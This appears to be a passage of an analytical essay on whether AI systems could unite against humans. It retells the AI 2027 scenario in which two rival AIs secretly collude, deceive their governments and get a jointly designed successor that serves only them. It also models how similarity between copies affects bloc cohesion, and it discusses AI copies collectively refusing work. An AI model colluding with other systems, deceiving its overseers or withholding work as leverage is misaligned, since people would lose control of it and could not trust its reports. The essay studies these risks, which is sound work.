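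His argument also applies less well to a bloc that withholds work than to a panel of critics, where one honest member can expose a false answer to everyone. A small supplier that leaves the bloc can serve only as many customers as its chips allow, so the bloc could survive the loss of several small members.

Copies of one model fail Drexler's test of diversity almost by definition. A developer that asked five copies of a model to check a sixth would get something closer to one opinion than to six independent ones. Giving the copies opposing roles might help, but nobody knows how to ensure that one copy treats another as it would an unrelated model.

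### A deal between two different systems

Two systems that don't share weights would have to unite by bargaining. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the leading American system, Agent-5, does this with its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2. Their aims differ somewhat, and neither has the aims its developers intended. They secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. In 2029 they persuade their governments to replace both systems with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that supposedly serves everyone but actually serves the two of them.

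A joint successor would solve the usual problem of a cartel, that its members cheat, because it would replace both members. The difficult part is before the replacement, when each system has to check that the other hasn't hidden anything in the design and trust that the other side will really replace its chips. In the story, international monitors supervise the replacement, so the governments unwittingly enforce the bargain between their AI systems.

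The scenario treats copies of one model as a single actor only while they can communicate well. In its other ending, the company cuts off the shared memory of half a million copies of an earlier model, Agent-4. The copies still have the same weights and perhaps the same aims, but they can no longer coordinate easily and have to write to one another in English, which people and weaker models can read.

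*AI 2027* is fiction and can't show that such a deal is likely. It also assumes that each country has one clear leader. A follow-up from the same project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), instead has three American companies within a month of each other, because that looked more realistic at the start of 2026. With three close competitors, a joint successor would have to satisfy more parties, and any system left out of the deal would have a reason to expose it.

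### How similarity changes each structure

The cohesion condition can include similarity. Suppose a member thinks that if it cheats, there is a chance q that all the others will cheat at the same moment, which would leave nothing extra to take. If it stays, they all stay. Cheating is then worth only (1 − q)V on average, and the member stays if

δ ≥ 1 − s/(1 − q)

where δ is again the weight it puts on the next period and s is its share of the gain.

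| Member | Weight needed if q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One of two equals | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One of five equals | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| Small member with 10% | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.8 |

Nobody has measured q for AI agents, and it matters only to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Five leading models from different developers probably have a low q, even if they make similar mistakes on tests, so a bloc of five would remain hard to hold together. If five companies had adapted the same open-weight model, q could be much higher, and the bloc might behave as though it had one or two members.

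A single dominant system gains the most from similarity, because copies of one model would hold most of the bloc's capacity. Those copies would probably be more united than separate firms but less united than one mind, particularly if they worked for different customers and couldn't talk to one another. A 60% share is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much work the system could withhold.

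A thousand owners of the same open-weight model outside the bloc are separate suppliers, but if the model tends to refuse some job, all of them may at first refuse a customer who asks for it. The customer then has fewer real alternatives than the number of suppliers suggests. The refusals would probably not last, because the first owner to overcome them could share the fix with the others.

The developer of a closed model has the same advantage over a bloc. If copies of the model refuse to work, the developer can look for a single change that makes one copy work again and apply it to all of them, whereas someone would have to win over separate firms one by one.
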